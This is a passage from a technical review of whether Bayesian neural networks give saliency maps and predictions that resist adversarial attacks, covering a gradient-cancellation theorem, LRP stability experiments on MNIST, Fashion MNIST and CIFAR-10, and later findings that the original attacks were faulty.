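The posterior mean depends on the test input $x$ only through $K(x,X)$. For a fully connected network, the kernel depends on $x$ and a training input $x'$ only through the dot products $x\cdot x$, $x\cdot x'$ and $x'\cdot x'$. If $x$ moves in a direction $v$ perpendicular to the subspace, $x\cdot x$ changes at the rate $2\,v\cdot x$ and $x\cdot x'$ at the rate $v\cdot x'$. Both rates are zero because $x$ and $x'$ lie in the subspace. The posterior mean therefore has no slope in the direction $v$.

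This holds for any number of training examples. It also extends to classification, where the posterior mean is again $K(x,X)$ times a vector that doesn't depend on $x$.

The same calculation explains why the average is zero. The normal slope at $x$ is uncorrelated with the function's value at every training point, so the data provide no information about it. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, a Gaussian centred on zero. The variance doesn't shrink, and Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the gradients cancel only in expectation.

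The result also holds for the loss, not only the score. The component of the loss gradient normal to the data manifold is the product of two random quantities, the error and the slope of the score in the normal direction. Because this slope is independent of the score at $x$, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, which is zero.

In a fully connected network, each setting of the weights has a measure-preserving partner even at finite width. Reflecting the weight vector of each first-layer neuron in the data subspace gives this partner. Inputs in the subspace produce the same activations, so the likelihood is unchanged. The reflection preserves volume, and it also preserves the prior density if all first-layer weights have the same zero-mean Gaussian prior. The gradient component normal to the subspace changes sign, so it cancels exactly in the posterior average at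 any width and with any amount of data, provided the average exists. For a pixel that is zero in every image, the reflection flips the sign of every weight leaving that pixel.

The journal version replaces an assumption about equal measure with a proof, uses ordinary Gaussian priors and doesn't need infinite data. But it assumes that the data lie in a linear subspace, which excludes even the two-pixel example, because the line $x_2 = ½$ misses the origin. Centring the pixel values so that the line passes through zero would restore the cancellation in that example.

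One part of the theorem covers kernels that depend on $\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^l$ for any exponent $l$ above 1, but the proof works in general only for $l = 2$. A counterexample for other exponents is data on the line through the origin and $(1,2)$, with $v = (2,-1)$ perpendicular to it. For two points that differ by $(1,2)$, the kernel's slope in the direction $v$ is proportional to $2\cdot 1^{\,l-1} - 2^{\,l-1}$, which is zero for $l = 2$ but about 0.59 for $l = 1.5$. The mistake doesn't affect the usual squared-distance kernels or the result for neural networks.

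Bortolussi and colleagues checked the prediction on a regression problem with two input features and all the data on the line $x_1 = x_2$. They compared a Gaussian process, a BNN sampled with HMC and a deterministic network. The BNN and the deterministic network had 512 hidden neurons each. On the line, the average normal gradient was zero for the Gaussian process, approximately zero for the BNN and often nonzero for the deterministic network.

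In further runs, the BNN's average normal gradient fell as the network became wider, which the paper attributes to the approach to the infinite-width limit. The reflection argument suggests a different reason. If both input features had the same prior variance, the exact average was zero at every width, so the decrease was probably in the sampling error. The deterministic network's normal gradient also fell with width but remained much larger.

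### Curved manifolds and attacked inputs

Images do not fill a linear subspace, and Carbone and colleagues also state their theorem for curved manifolds, but this version goes wrong on a circle. Suppose the data densely cover the unit circle, without noise, and the true score is 1 everywhere on it. The tangent gradient is then zero, so by the theorem the averaged map should be blank.

An infinitely wide layer of randomly shifted cosine neurons can produce the kernel $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the functions vary. With this kernel, the posterior mean has an outward slope of −0.55 for $\ell = 1$ and −0.50 for $\ell = 0.1$. Widening the prior multiplies the kernel by a constant, which cancels out of the noiseless posterior mean. So the theorem fails on this manifold for Gaussian priors of any width.

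Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved manifolds, because many kernels give weight only to nearby training points and a small piece of a curved surface is almost flat. The circle example supports this in relative terms. A single function from the posterior has slopes normal to the circle of around $1/\ell$, or 10 for $\ell = 0.1$, so averaging removes about 95 per cent of the typical slope. But the remainder does not go to zero as $\ell$ shrinks.

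A more serious limitation for explanations is that the theorem covers only points on the manifold, and an attacked input usually lies off it. Add a quadratic term to the earlier example:

$$S(x) = g(x_1) + a\,x_2 + b\,x_2^2.$$

The average normal gradient is $\mathbb{E}[a] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[b]\,x_2$. If $a$ has mean zero, this is zero on the line $x_2 = 0$ and $0.4\,\mathbb{E}[b]$ at $x_2 = 0.2$, the largest change to a pixel that Carbone and colleagues allowed in their attacks. The reflection argument can't remove the $\mathbb{E}[b]$ term, because $x_2^2$ is the same on both sides of the line.

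Nor is there any reason to expect $b$ to have mean zero. With the squared-distance kernel and data on $x_2 = 0$, the posterior mean is

$$m(x_1,x_2) = m(x_1,0)\,e^{-x_2^2/2\ell^2}.$$

Away from the data, the posterior mean falls back towards the prior mean of zero, so $\mathbb{E}[b] = -m(x_1,0)/2\ell^2$. For a score of 1 on the line and $\ell = 0.5$, the average normal gradient at $x_2 = 0.2$ is −0.74. The prior causes this slope, so drawing more samples would only estimate it more accurately.

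The stability of an averaged map depends on the average Hessian. If the manifold is a linear subspace, the average normal gradient is zero everywhere on it, and so are the average Hessian's mixed entries, which have one derivative along the manifold and one off it. Averaging would therefore cancel the rapidly oscillating corner-pixel term of $S''$ in the earlier example. The theorem doesn't cover entries with both derivatives off the manifold. For MNIST, again with 30 manifold directions, about 7 per cent of the Hessian's entries are mixed and about 92.5 per cent have both derivatives off the manifold.

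Averaging may still reduce those entries, since their random parts also cancel. In the regression test, the BNN and the Gaussian process had much smaller average normal gradients than the deterministic network, even away from the line. However, the size of these gradients depended strongly on the assumed observation noise, and lower noise gave larger gradients off the line. These measurements are useful evidence for a two-dimensional problem, but the theorem doesn't predict them.

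### From gradients to relevance scores

Carbone and colleagues claim that their stability result holds for any gradient-based attribution method. This follows almost immediately for gradient times input, because the method multiplies each gradient component by a pixel value that is the same for every network. The result also holds for Integrated Gradients if the data lie on a linear subspace and the baseline is zero, since the straight path from the baseline to the input then stays in the subspace.

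Applying a non-linear function to the gradients before averaging, such as the commonly used absolute value, can break the cancellation. For $a\sim\mathcal{N}(0,100)$, the average of $|a|$ is about 8, and drawing more samples does not reduce it. One has to average the signed maps before taking absolute values.

For LRP, Carbone and colleagues rely on deep Taylor decomposition, which expands the score around a root point $x^*$, a similar input with a score of zero. The relevance of feature $i$ is then

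$$R_i(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x^*)\,(x_i-x_i^*).$$

They assume that the root lies on the data manifold, where the theorem applies and all the networks agree on which points are roots. But they also describe a procedure that finds the root nearest to $x$, and the nearest root usually lies off the manifold and differs between networks. For $S = x_1 + a\,x_2$, it gives the relevance scores

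$$R = \frac{S(x)}{1+a^2}\,(1,\;a^2).$$

The spurious gradient enters as a square, so opposite signs no longer cancel.

The propagation rules differ in the same way. The table uses two partner networks without hidden layers, $S = x_1 + 10x_2$ and $S = x_1 - 10x_2$. The input is $(1, 0.05)$, slightly off the line $x_2 = 0$, and each cell gives the relevance of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Method | $a = 10$ | $a = -10$ | Average |
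|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1, 10 | 1, −10 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 0.5 | 1, −0.5 | 1, 0 |
| LRP, Epsilon rule, ε = 0.1 | 0.94, 0.47 | 0.83, −0.42 | 0.89, 0.03 |
| LRP, Gamma rule, γ = 0.1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.92, −0.42 | 0.96, 0.04 |
| LRP, Alpha-Beta rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Deep Taylor, nearest root | 0.01, 1.49 | 0.00, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.99 |

The Epsilon and Gamma rules come close to full cancellation. The Alpha-Beta rule discards the negative contribution that should have cancelled the positive one, so a quarter of the averaged relevance goes to a feature that never mattered in the data. This doesn't make the rule unstable, and it tolerated random noise well. But if its Bayesian maps turn out to be more stable than its deterministic ones, the cancellation theorem doesn't fully explain the improvement.

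Carbone and colleagues also extend the theorem to internal layers, where the map shows which pixels determine a hidden activation. They argue that the same vanishing property holds because these maps use derivatives of part of the same network. But training fixes only the final output on the manifold. Two networks can produce the same output for every image and have entirely different hidden activations, so a partner that matches the output need not match the internal layer.

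On a linear subspace, the reflection argument fills this gap because reflection reverses the normal gradient of every hidden activation without changing the activations on the data. But the averages are still uninformative about individual neurons. Swapping two neurons in a fully connected layer, along with their weights, changes neither the network's output nor the prior probability. The fifth neuron in one posterior sample need not correspond to the fifth in another, so under the exact posterior all neurons in the layer have the same average map. The maps for individual hidden neurons can stay distinct after averaging only if the sampler stays near one arrangement of the neurons, as VI and short HMC runs probably do.

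## What the experiments on Bayesian explanations found

The cancellation theorem does not cover attacked inputs that lie off the data manifold, and averaging over 100 posterior samples leaves some of the spurious gradient, so only experiments can show whether averaged maps are more stable in practice. Carbone and colleagues presented their experiments as a workshop poster in 2021 and published the paper at a neural network conference in 2022. A chapter of Carbone's thesis describes the same work. These are three versions of one study, so their agreement is not a replication.

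### How the study was set up

Each BNN had a deterministic counterpart with the same architecture. The architecture depended on the dataset and on the method of approximating the posterior:

| Dataset | Posterior | Network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion MNIST | HMC | Fully connected, two hidden layers |
| MNIST, Fashion MNIST | VI | Two convolutional layers and an output layer |
| CIFAR-10 | VI | ResNet20, a deeper convolutional network |

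These comparisons used HMC only with fully connected networks and VI only with convolutional ones, so the results can't show whether HMC samples, which take more computation, give more stable maps than VI.

For each dataset, Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 test images, chosen at random but balanced across the ten classes. They used FGSM and PGD and let each pixel change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is 51 of 255 brightness levels, which a person would notice, and more than six times the limit in the trailer-truck example.

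They then computed LRP maps with the Epsilon, Gamma and Alpha-Beta rules for the network's output and internal layers, and measured the overlap between the top 20 per cent of pixels before and after the attack. They evaluated the BNNs with 10, 50 and 100 posterior samples. An adversarially trained network served as a second baseline.

### Attacks on the prediction

On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the saliency maps of Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) kept more of their top pixels under attack than those of deterministic networks did. This held for both attacks (FGSM and PGD), both inference methods (HMC and VI), and all three LRP rules. It also held in the internal layers. The BNNs' maps were also more stable than those of adversarially trained networks.

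The size of the improvement is harder to establish because the final paper plots the difference in overlap between the BNN and the deterministic network for each image, but gives no mean or median in the text. An earlier version of the paper plotted the overlaps themselves, for the top 10 and top 30 pixels and attacks of up to 0.25. Carbone and colleagues described the Bayesian overlaps for the output as "very close to one" and the deterministic ones as very low, particularly for the top 10 pixels. That suggests a large effect on these two datasets.

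In the earlier version, the overlaps also rose with the number of posterior samples. Cancelling normal gradients would produce this pattern, but so would averaging away any other random difference between the sampled networks. An ensemble of ordinary networks, trained from different random starting weights, would have been a useful control. If its averaged maps were as stable as the BNN's, little of the stability would be due to the posterior.

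The results for the Alpha-Beta rule don't fit the theorem well. This rule discards negative contributions, yet its Bayesian maps were also more stable than its deterministic ones, so something other than the cancellation of signed gradients must have contributed. Smoothing may have contributed, because an average over networks with kinks in different places changes more gradually than any one of them.

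In the earlier version, the HMC overlaps were similar across layers, whereas the VI overlaps spread out in the intermediate layer and were high again at the output. Carbone and colleagues suggest that changes in the early and late layers compensate for each other. The HMC and VI networks had different architectures, so the difference between their results may have nothing to do with the posterior approximation.

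### How well the HMC chains explored the posterior

The paper and the thesis print different settings for HMC:

| Setting | Paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per hidden layer, MNIST | 512 | 1,024 |
| Activation | Leaky ReLU | ReLU |
| Step size, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Step size, Fashion MNIST | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Steps per sample | 10 | 10 |
| Warm-up samples | 100 | 100 |

Leaky ReLU passes on a small fraction of negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The step size matters far more. For a particle of unit mass, HMC's simulated motion over the landscape $V(w)$ is stable only if

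$$\eta < \frac{2}{\sqrt{\lambda}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the largest curvature of the landscape. For $\eta = 0.5$, the curvature has to stay below 16. The landscape adds up the losses of 60,000 training images, so the average image could contribute no more than about 0.0003 to it in any direction. That seems implausibly flat for a trained classifier. If the landscape curves more sharply, the simulated particle gains energy at every step and the acceptance test rejects nearly every proposal. The chain then repeats the same weights, and the supposed posterior average is just one network.

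A step size of 0.002 avoids this problem, but ten steps then move each weight only about 0.02 from one sample to the next. If a pixel is black in every training image, the data provide no information about the weights attached to it, so their posterior is the same as their prior. These weights produce the off-manifold gradients that averaging should cancel. With a standard normal prior, however, consecutive samples of such a weight have a correlation of $\cos(0.02) \approx 0.9998$, and averaging 100 of them removes less than 1 per cent of the variance.

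Many HMC programs, including Pyro, the library that Carbone used, adjust the step size during warm-up. If Carbone's runs did this, the printed values are only starting points and neither calculation applies. If they didn't, cancellation over the posterior can hardly explain the stability of the HMC maps. VI doesn't have this problem because its samples are independent, and the VI networks also had more stable maps.

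### One digit with two scores

The overlaps of 0.46 and 0.68 for the MNIST digit in the opening section come from the final paper. The corresponding figure in the earlier version gives 0.58 for the deterministic network and 0.93 for the BNN. Both figures use fully connected networks, a failed FGSM attack, and maps made with the Epsilon rule and 100 posterior samples. The main difference is that the earlier figure compares the top 100 pixels, about 13 per cent of the image, while the final one compares the top 30 per cent.

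This explains the odd description of the two Bayesian maps as "essentially identical". Carbone and colleagues used the phrase in the earlier version, where 93 of the top 100 pixels stayed the same, and kept it when they changed the score.

The description may even be fairer than 0.68 suggests. If black has the value zero, the top 30 per cent typically consists of the digit's 150 or so pixels and 85 background pixels tied at zero relevance. Suppose that the whole digit stays in the selection after the attack, and that the background pixels which gain relevance have nothing to do with how the software broke the ties. Two unrelated choices of 85 pixels from a background of 634 share about 11. The overlap is then

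$$\frac{150 + 11}{235} \approx 0.69.$$

So a score of 0.68 is about what one would expect even if every pixel of the digit had stayed in the selection. Ties don't affect the earlier score, because the top 100 pixels fit inside the digit. On this reading, the Bayesian map changed very little, and the deterministic map changed a lot under either score. However, both figures show a single image chosen as an illustration.

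### What the significance tests measure

Carbone and colleagues compared the BNNs with the adversarially trained networks using the Mann-Whitney U test. The test counts how often the BNN's score is higher across all pairs of scores, one from each network. If the two networks had the same distribution of scores, the BNN's score would be higher in about half of the pairs. A significant result means that it was higher more often than chance would explain.

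With 500 images per network, even a small advantage is highly statistically significant. The share of pairs that the BNN wins has a standard error of about 0.018 under the null hypothesis, so winning 53 per cent of them gives a p-value below 0.05. Winning 57 per cent gives a p-value below 0.0001, which is marked in the plots with the maximum number of asterisks, the same number that would appear if the BNN won every pair.

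The test also treats the two sets of scores as independent, although both networks were presumably evaluated on the same 500 test images. A paired test would suit this design better and would probably detect smaller differences. Neither test could show whether the result would hold after retraining. Using 500 images gives a precise measure of one trained network's stability, but that network may happen to have unusually stable maps, and a second training run might give a different result.

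The strength of the adversarially trained baseline depends on the attack used to train it. In a separate experiment in her thesis, Carbone trained MNIST networks on one kind of attack and tested them on several, using perturbed images made against an ordinary network. The network trained on FGSM images classified 98.9 per cent of FGSM test images correctly but only 32.6 per cent of PGD images. A network trained against one attack may therefore be a weak baseline under another, and its saliency maps may also be worse.

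### The CIFAR-10 result

On CIFAR-10, the BNN's maps were only modestly more stable than the deterministic network's, and the earlier version of the paper calls the improvement marginal. In the final paper and the thesis, Carbone and colleagues attribute this to the data, which probably don't meet the theorem's conditions. CIFAR-10's training set is only a sixth smaller than MNIST's, so the complexity of its photographs must account for most of the difference.

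The earlier version instead attributes this result to VI, which may approximate the posterior too coarsely for a network as deep as ResNet20. As evidence, Carbone and colleagues note that the BNN and the deterministic network had comparable accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, whereas the BNNs on the small datasets resisted attacks much better than their deterministic counterparts. They add that the loss of robust predictions strongly affected the explanations.

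On CIFAR-10, the BNN lost its advantage in prediction and most of its advantage in explanation. A very narrow approximate posterior could explain this, because the sampled networks would be nearly identical and averaging them would protect neither the prediction nor the map. But the result also fits a less favorable interpretation of the MNIST results, in which Bayesian maps are stable only when the attack fails to disturb the network.

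Measuring how much the sampled networks disagree could help separate these explanations. If their normal gradients vary widely but don't average out, that would suggest that the theorem's conditions don't hold. Nearly identical gradients would instead suggest that the approximation is at fault.

### Attacks aimed at the explanation

FGSM and PGD change the saliency map only as a side effect. Carbone and colleagues therefore also attacked the maps directly, using the top-k and region attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues and the softplus-based attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, which steers a map towards a chosen target. Each was tested on one dataset with one type of posterior:

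| Attack | Dataset | Network | Posterior | Pixels compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | MNIST | Convolutional | VI | Top 20% |
| Region | Fashion MNIST | Fully connected | VI | Top 20% |
| Softplus-based | MNIST | Fully connected | HMC | Top 60% |

The thesis reports that the Bayesian maps were more stable in these tests too. It uses the attacks to approximate the worst case near each image because they are designed to damage the explanation. But any attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case change, and the searches for these attacks were short.

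Carbone and colleagues ran all three attacks for ten iterations. For the top-k and region attacks, Ghorbani and colleagues had used 300 steps of 0.5 with a budget of 8, so each step was a sixteenth of the budget. Carbone and colleagues kept the step of 0.5. If their pixels ranged from 0 to 1 and the budget was again 0.2, one step was two and a half times the entire budget. After every step, the algorithm would have clipped each pixel to 0.2 above or below its original value, or to the edge of the valid range, so the search could only have jumped between extreme perturbations without refining any of them.

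If the step instead refers to a scale from 0 to 255, ten steps change a pixel by at most 5 levels, while the budget allows 51. Under either reading, ten iterations with this step size search poorly. More iterations with a smaller step would show whether the overlap keeps falling.

The choice of target region also weakened the region attack. Carbone and colleagues chose 20 per cent of the pixels at random, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues had picked a meaningful region, the cloud above the truck. Pushing relevance into a region that already contains important pixels may not change the map much.

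The target of the softplus-based attack was the map of another randomly chosen test image. The search took ten gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and gave equal weight to matching the target map and preserving the output. Carbone and colleagues scored the result by its overlap with the original map, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues had judged success by resemblance to the target. Overlap with the original doesn't show whether the attack reached its target. If it fails to do so on either network, the comparison isn't very informative about what a competent attacker could do.

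Selecting the top 60 per cent of pixels makes the problem worse on MNIST. The selection holds 470 pixels, enough for all 150 pixels of a typical digit and 320 pixels of background. An attack could completely rearrange the relevance inside the digit without removing any of its pixels from the selection. If the software breaks ties in the background arbitrarily, the expected overlap is about 0.66, compared with 0.60 for two random selections. Differences between networks on this score therefore mostly reflect changes in the background.

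It is also unclear what the attacks were trying to change. For FGSM, the paper states explicitly that the attacker averages the loss gradient over the posterior. For the explanation attacks, it gives formulas in terms of a map $R(x)$ without specifying whether this is the posterior-mean map. There are at least two possibilities:

- The attacker differentiates the posterior-mean map. This is the right test, because it targets the explanation that a user would see. With 100 samples, ten iterations and 500 images, it takes 500,000 computations of a map and its gradient for each LRP rule.
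- The attacker differentiates the map of one sampled network, and Carbone and colleagues then evaluate the average. In this case the BNN has an unfair advantage, since the attack targets one of the hundred maps while the deterministic network faces an attack on its only map.

Suppose the most important pixel has a relevance of 10 in each of 100 sampled networks, and an attack reduces it to 0 in the one network it targets without affecting the others. The pixel's relevance in the averaged map then drops only to 9.9. An attack on the average might have reduced the pixel's relevance moderately in all 100 maps, enough to push it out of the top group.

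### Stable maps or failed attacks?

Most of the attacks on the BNNs barely changed their predictions. The stable maps might simply be a by-product of this, since a network's explanation is unlikely to change much if the network hardly reacts to the perturbation. Another experiment in Carbone's thesis shows how large the difference in predictions can be. It used attacks on 1,000 MNIST test images to compare a deterministic network, an ensemble of 100 deterministic networks and a BNN trained with VI. The VI settings reported for this BNN match those of the MNIST network in the explanation experiments.

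| Network | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 97.7% | 21.2% | 1.5% |
| Ensemble of 100 | 99.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| BNN | 96.1% | 90.0% | 89.8% |

The attacks worked as well against the ensemble as against the single network, so averaging alone doesn't explain the BNN's resistance. But PGD, normally the stronger attack, was hardly more effective than FGSM against the BNN. The attacker may therefore have gotten little useful information from the gradients.

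Carbone and colleagues address the by-product explanation with scatterplots of each test image's softmax robustness against the top-k overlap of its LRP maps. In the deterministic networks, the overlap was about equally low for images with a softmax robustness near 1 and images on which the attack worked. In the BNNs, the overlap rose with softmax robustness, and the correlation became stronger with more posterior samples.

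They conclude that a stable prediction does not guarantee a stable map, because the deterministic networks made many stable predictions whose maps were unstable. This is a good argument against the simplest form of the by-product explanation, in which only the change in probabilities matters. If that were true, deterministic and Bayesian maps would be equally stable when their predictions were equally stable.

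However, the attack may have disturbed the two networks by different amounts even though their softmax outputs were equally robust, because in a confident network the raw score that LRP explains can change a great deal while the softmax probabilities barely change.

A BNN that averages over disagreeing networks is usually less confident than a deterministic network. If 90 of 100 sampled networks are certain of a class and the other ten are undecided, the average probability is 0.95, and smaller changes in the undecided networks' scores noticeably affect that average. A softmax robustness near 1 is therefore stronger evidence that the perturbation did not disturb the network if the network is such a BNN than if it is deterministic. Matching the images by the change in raw score would make the comparison fairer.

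The BNN's maps may also look more stable because the perturbations used against it were less effective. Against a deterministic network, FGSM follows gradient signs that point in a direction the network is sensitive to. If the BNN's average gradient is mostly sampling noise, its perturbation is closer to random noise of the same size, which usually changes maps less than a perturbation in a sensitive direction.

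One could test this by showing each network the images made to attack the other, or by adding the same random noise to the images for both. If the Bayesian maps changed less in both cases, weak attacks could not be the whole explanation. The comparison with adversarially trained networks gives Carbone and colleagues some support, since those networks are also trained to withstand attacks but had less stable maps. How much support it gives depends on how well those networks' predictions held up against the same attacks.

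The positive correlation in the BNNs doesn't indicate whether their overall stability comes from cancelled gradients or from weak attacks, because in either case an attack that changes the prediction more should also change the explanation more. Larger samples can strengthen the correlation just by removing noise from both scores.

Carbone and colleagues also suggest that the attacks which do affect a BNN probably follow the data manifold, changing the image in ways that ought to change its explanation. They did not measure the direction of these perturbations, but on MNIST one could do so with the nearest-neighbour method of Anders and colleagues, which estimates 30 tangent directions at each image. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a random perturbation would have about 4 per cent of its squared length in those 30 directions. If the successful attacks on a BNN had a much larger share there,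 and the unsuccessful ones did not, the correlation would support the geometric account.

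## Whether the attacks on Bayesian networks were strong enough

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is faulty. Carbone and colleagues expected Bayesian explanations to be stable partly because their earlier work had found that Bayesian predictions resist gradient-based attacks. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the code behind that earlier result and concluded that the apparent robustness was due to faulty attacks.

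### Errors in the original attacks

The code had three problems:

- The attack averaged the loss gradients of the sampled networks. It should have averaged their predictions and then taken the gradient of the loss of that average.
- The network had already turned its scores into probabilities with a softmax, and the attack's loss function applied a second softmax to those probabilities. In a ten-class problem, this turns a prediction that is certain of one class into 0.23 for that class and 0.09 for each of the others.
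- The networks' raw scores were so large that numerical overflow made many of the gradients zero.

To avoid the overflow, Feng and colleagues divided the raw scores by 100 while searching for perturbations, then tested the perturbed images on the original network. The table gives the accuracy on MNIST before and after the corrections. The original figures come from the 2020 paper by Carbone and colleagues, who also tried a random attack that moves every pixel up or down by the full budget.

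| Attack | Budget per pixel | HMC | VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 0.1 | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| FGSM, original | 0.1 | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| PGD, original, 15 steps | 0.1 | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| FGSM, corrected | 0.3 | 11.62% | 51.45% |
| PGD, corrected, 40 steps | 0.3 | 2.19% | 0.07% |

The corrected attacks appear to have used three times the budget, and the corrected PGD took more steps. The table therefore overstates how much the corrections alone lowered the accuracy.

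Even so, the original figures are suspicious at the smaller budget. Random signs lowered the HMC network's accuracy to 85 per cent, while PGD left it at 97 per cent. Random signs also lowered accuracy more than PGD did for both Fashion MNIST networks. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that vanishing gradients protect the network. But a random perturbation also lies within the budget, so the HMC network's worst-case accuracy can't be above 85 per cent. PGD seems to have done almost nothing to that network, since its accuracy on unperturbed images was about 95 per cent and a test on 500 images has a standard error of about one percentage point.

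Feng and colleagues also found the averaging error and the double softmax in the code of another paper on Bayesian robustness. In that paper, an HMC network kept 40 per cent accuracy on Fashion MNIST at an attack budget of 0.1. They expect that a correct attack at the same budget would reduce accuracy to around 6 per cent.

### New tests with corrected attacks

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks. The table shows results for a four-layer convolutional network, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion MNIST. PGD took 40 steps, with 10 posterior samples at each step, and the final predictions averaged 100 samples.

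| Network | MNIST, unperturbed | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 21.44% | 0.57% | 6.73% |
| VI | 99.21% | 2.60% | 0.64% | 5.50% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 10.19% | 0.52% | 5.37% |
| Deterministic | 99.34% | 37.18% | 1.10% | 8.02% |

The deterministic network did slightly better than the Bayesian ones under PGD, but the difference means little because every network failed. Such large budgets could hide a modest Bayesian advantage at smaller ones. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with smaller budgets, varying the prior variance, the learning rate and other training settings. They found no marked advantage for BNNs, although accuracy at small budgets depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed.

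The HMC result is less decisive than it looks. The appendix describes a chain trained on 10,000 images, with 20 steps of size 0.001 between samples. These settings move the weights about as little as those in Carbone's thesis, so the 100 samples may again be nearly identical networks. The appendix reports an accuracy of around 96 per cent for this chain, but the table reports 99.26 per cent, so the network in the table may have used other settings. Feng and colleagues note that their HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, so the robustness of larger ones remains an open question.

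### Why the order of averaging matters

Let $p_i$ be the probability that sampled network $i$ gives the true class. Its loss is $-\log p_i$, with gradient $-\nabla p_i/p_i$. The original attack takes the plain average of these gradients. The corrected attack uses the average prediction $\bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i$ and follows

$$-\nabla \log \bar p \;=\; \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\left(-\frac{\nabla p_i}{p_i}\right).$$

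This is a weighted average of the same gradients, with the most weight on networks that still give the true class a high probability. In the plain average, networks that already give it a low probability $p_i$ can dominate, because dividing by a small $p_i$ makes their gradients large.

Suppose two sampled networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true class, and these probabilities change at rates of −0.2 and +0.1 as one pixel's value increases. The loss gradients are 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 and −0.1/0.1 = −1, so their average is about −0.39. The average prediction is 0.5 and its slope is −0.05, so the gradient of its loss is 0.05/0.5 = +0.1.

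The original attack would darken the pixel and the corrected one would brighten it. If the slopes stay constant, darkening it by 0.1 raises the average probability of the true class from 0.5 to 0.505, while brightening it by 0.1 lowers that probability to 0.495.

The errors interact. In a ten-class problem where one wrong class holds all the remaining probability, applying softmax twice changes the averaged gradient in this example from −0.39 to about +0.03, which has the correct sign. The second softmax makes the loss almost linear in the probabilities, and the order of averaging doesn't matter for a linear loss. Feng and colleagues corrected all the problems together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed.

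### Gradients that are exactly zero

Zero gradients are probably the most damaging of the three problems. If the true class's raw score exceeds all the others by more than about 104, standard single-precision arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to zero, and the loss gradient becomes exactly zero. A suitable perturbation might still close the gap. Dividing the scores by 100 reduces a gap of 200 to 2 and restores a usable gradient.

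FGSM and PGD change each pixel in proportion to the sign of its gradient, so they don't change an image whose gradient is zero everywhere. The evaluation then counts that image as a successful defence. This is gradient masking, and averaging over the posterior removes it only if some of the sampled networks have usable gradients.

### What this means for the theorem

Feng and colleagues do not contest the cancellation theorem, but they say it doesn't seem to support the experimental results. Correcting the order of averaging doesn't invalidate the theorem, because on a linear subspace the reflection argument also applies to the average probability. Neither that probability nor its loss therefore has a slope off the subspace.

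A corrected attack can still succeed by moving along the manifold. PGD usually leaves the manifold after its first step, so the theorem no longer applies.

The FGSM result is harder to reconcile with complete cancellation in practice, because FGSM uses only the gradient at the unperturbed image. A single FGSM step lowered the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST from 99.26 to 21.44 per cent. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, equal to the attack budget. Judging by the reported scores, the network misclassified at most roughly 6 per cent of the noisy images. The average gradient at the image was evidently much more useful than noise for finding a damaging perturbation. Either the gradient's off-manifold component had not cancelled, or its component along the manifold was enough to mislead the network.

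### Evidence in favour of Bayesian robustness

The strongest published evidence for Bayesian robustness comes from Bortolussi and colleagues, who extended the 2020 study. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and attacked them with a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion MNIST. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which searches for a perturbation by optimizing a different objective. The columns for the three attacks give the share of test images on which each attack failed.

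| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, unperturbed | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deterministic | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST | VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST | HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Fashion MNIST | Deterministic | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Fashion MNIST | VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Fashion MNIST | HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

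The differences are large, even at attack budgets that don't defeat every network. But Bortolussi and colleagues still define the attack by averaging gradients over the posterior, here with 50 samples, so the results are open to the same objection about the order of averaging.

The HMC network was also seven percentage points less accurate than the deterministic one on unperturbed MNIST images. It may simply have been a smoother function. Feng and colleagues cite a study of VI by Blaas and Roberts in which narrow priors made networks smoother and more robust but prevented them from fitting the data well. A deterministic network with enough weight decay to lower its accuracy to 91 per cent would be a useful comparison.

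Bortolussi and colleagues counter that, across more than 1,000 networks with different settings, the more accurate HMC networks were also more robust to FGSM. If robustness came at the expense of fit, one would expect the opposite. But gradient masking could also produce this pattern, because more accurate networks are often more confident, and gradients vanish in very confident networks.

Their gradient-free attack, ZOO, is a more direct test for gradient masking. It estimates the gradient by querying the network on slightly altered images and comparing the outputs. For a BNN, the attacker queries the averaged prediction, so the averaging correctly comes before the gradient estimate. ZOO was substantially less effective against the BNNs than against the deterministic networks, and BNNs trained with HMC resisted it better than those trained with VI.

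This supports the Bayesian side, but ZOO can fail even when a network is not robust. If rounding makes the output constant near an image, the estimated gradient is also zero. If every query draws new posterior samples, the random differences between draws can be larger than the effect of changing one pixel. Bortolussi and colleagues also adjusted the attack strength to the average robustness of each training method, so the networks did not all face equally strong attacks. If the more robust networks faced stronger attacks, the comparison understates their advantage.

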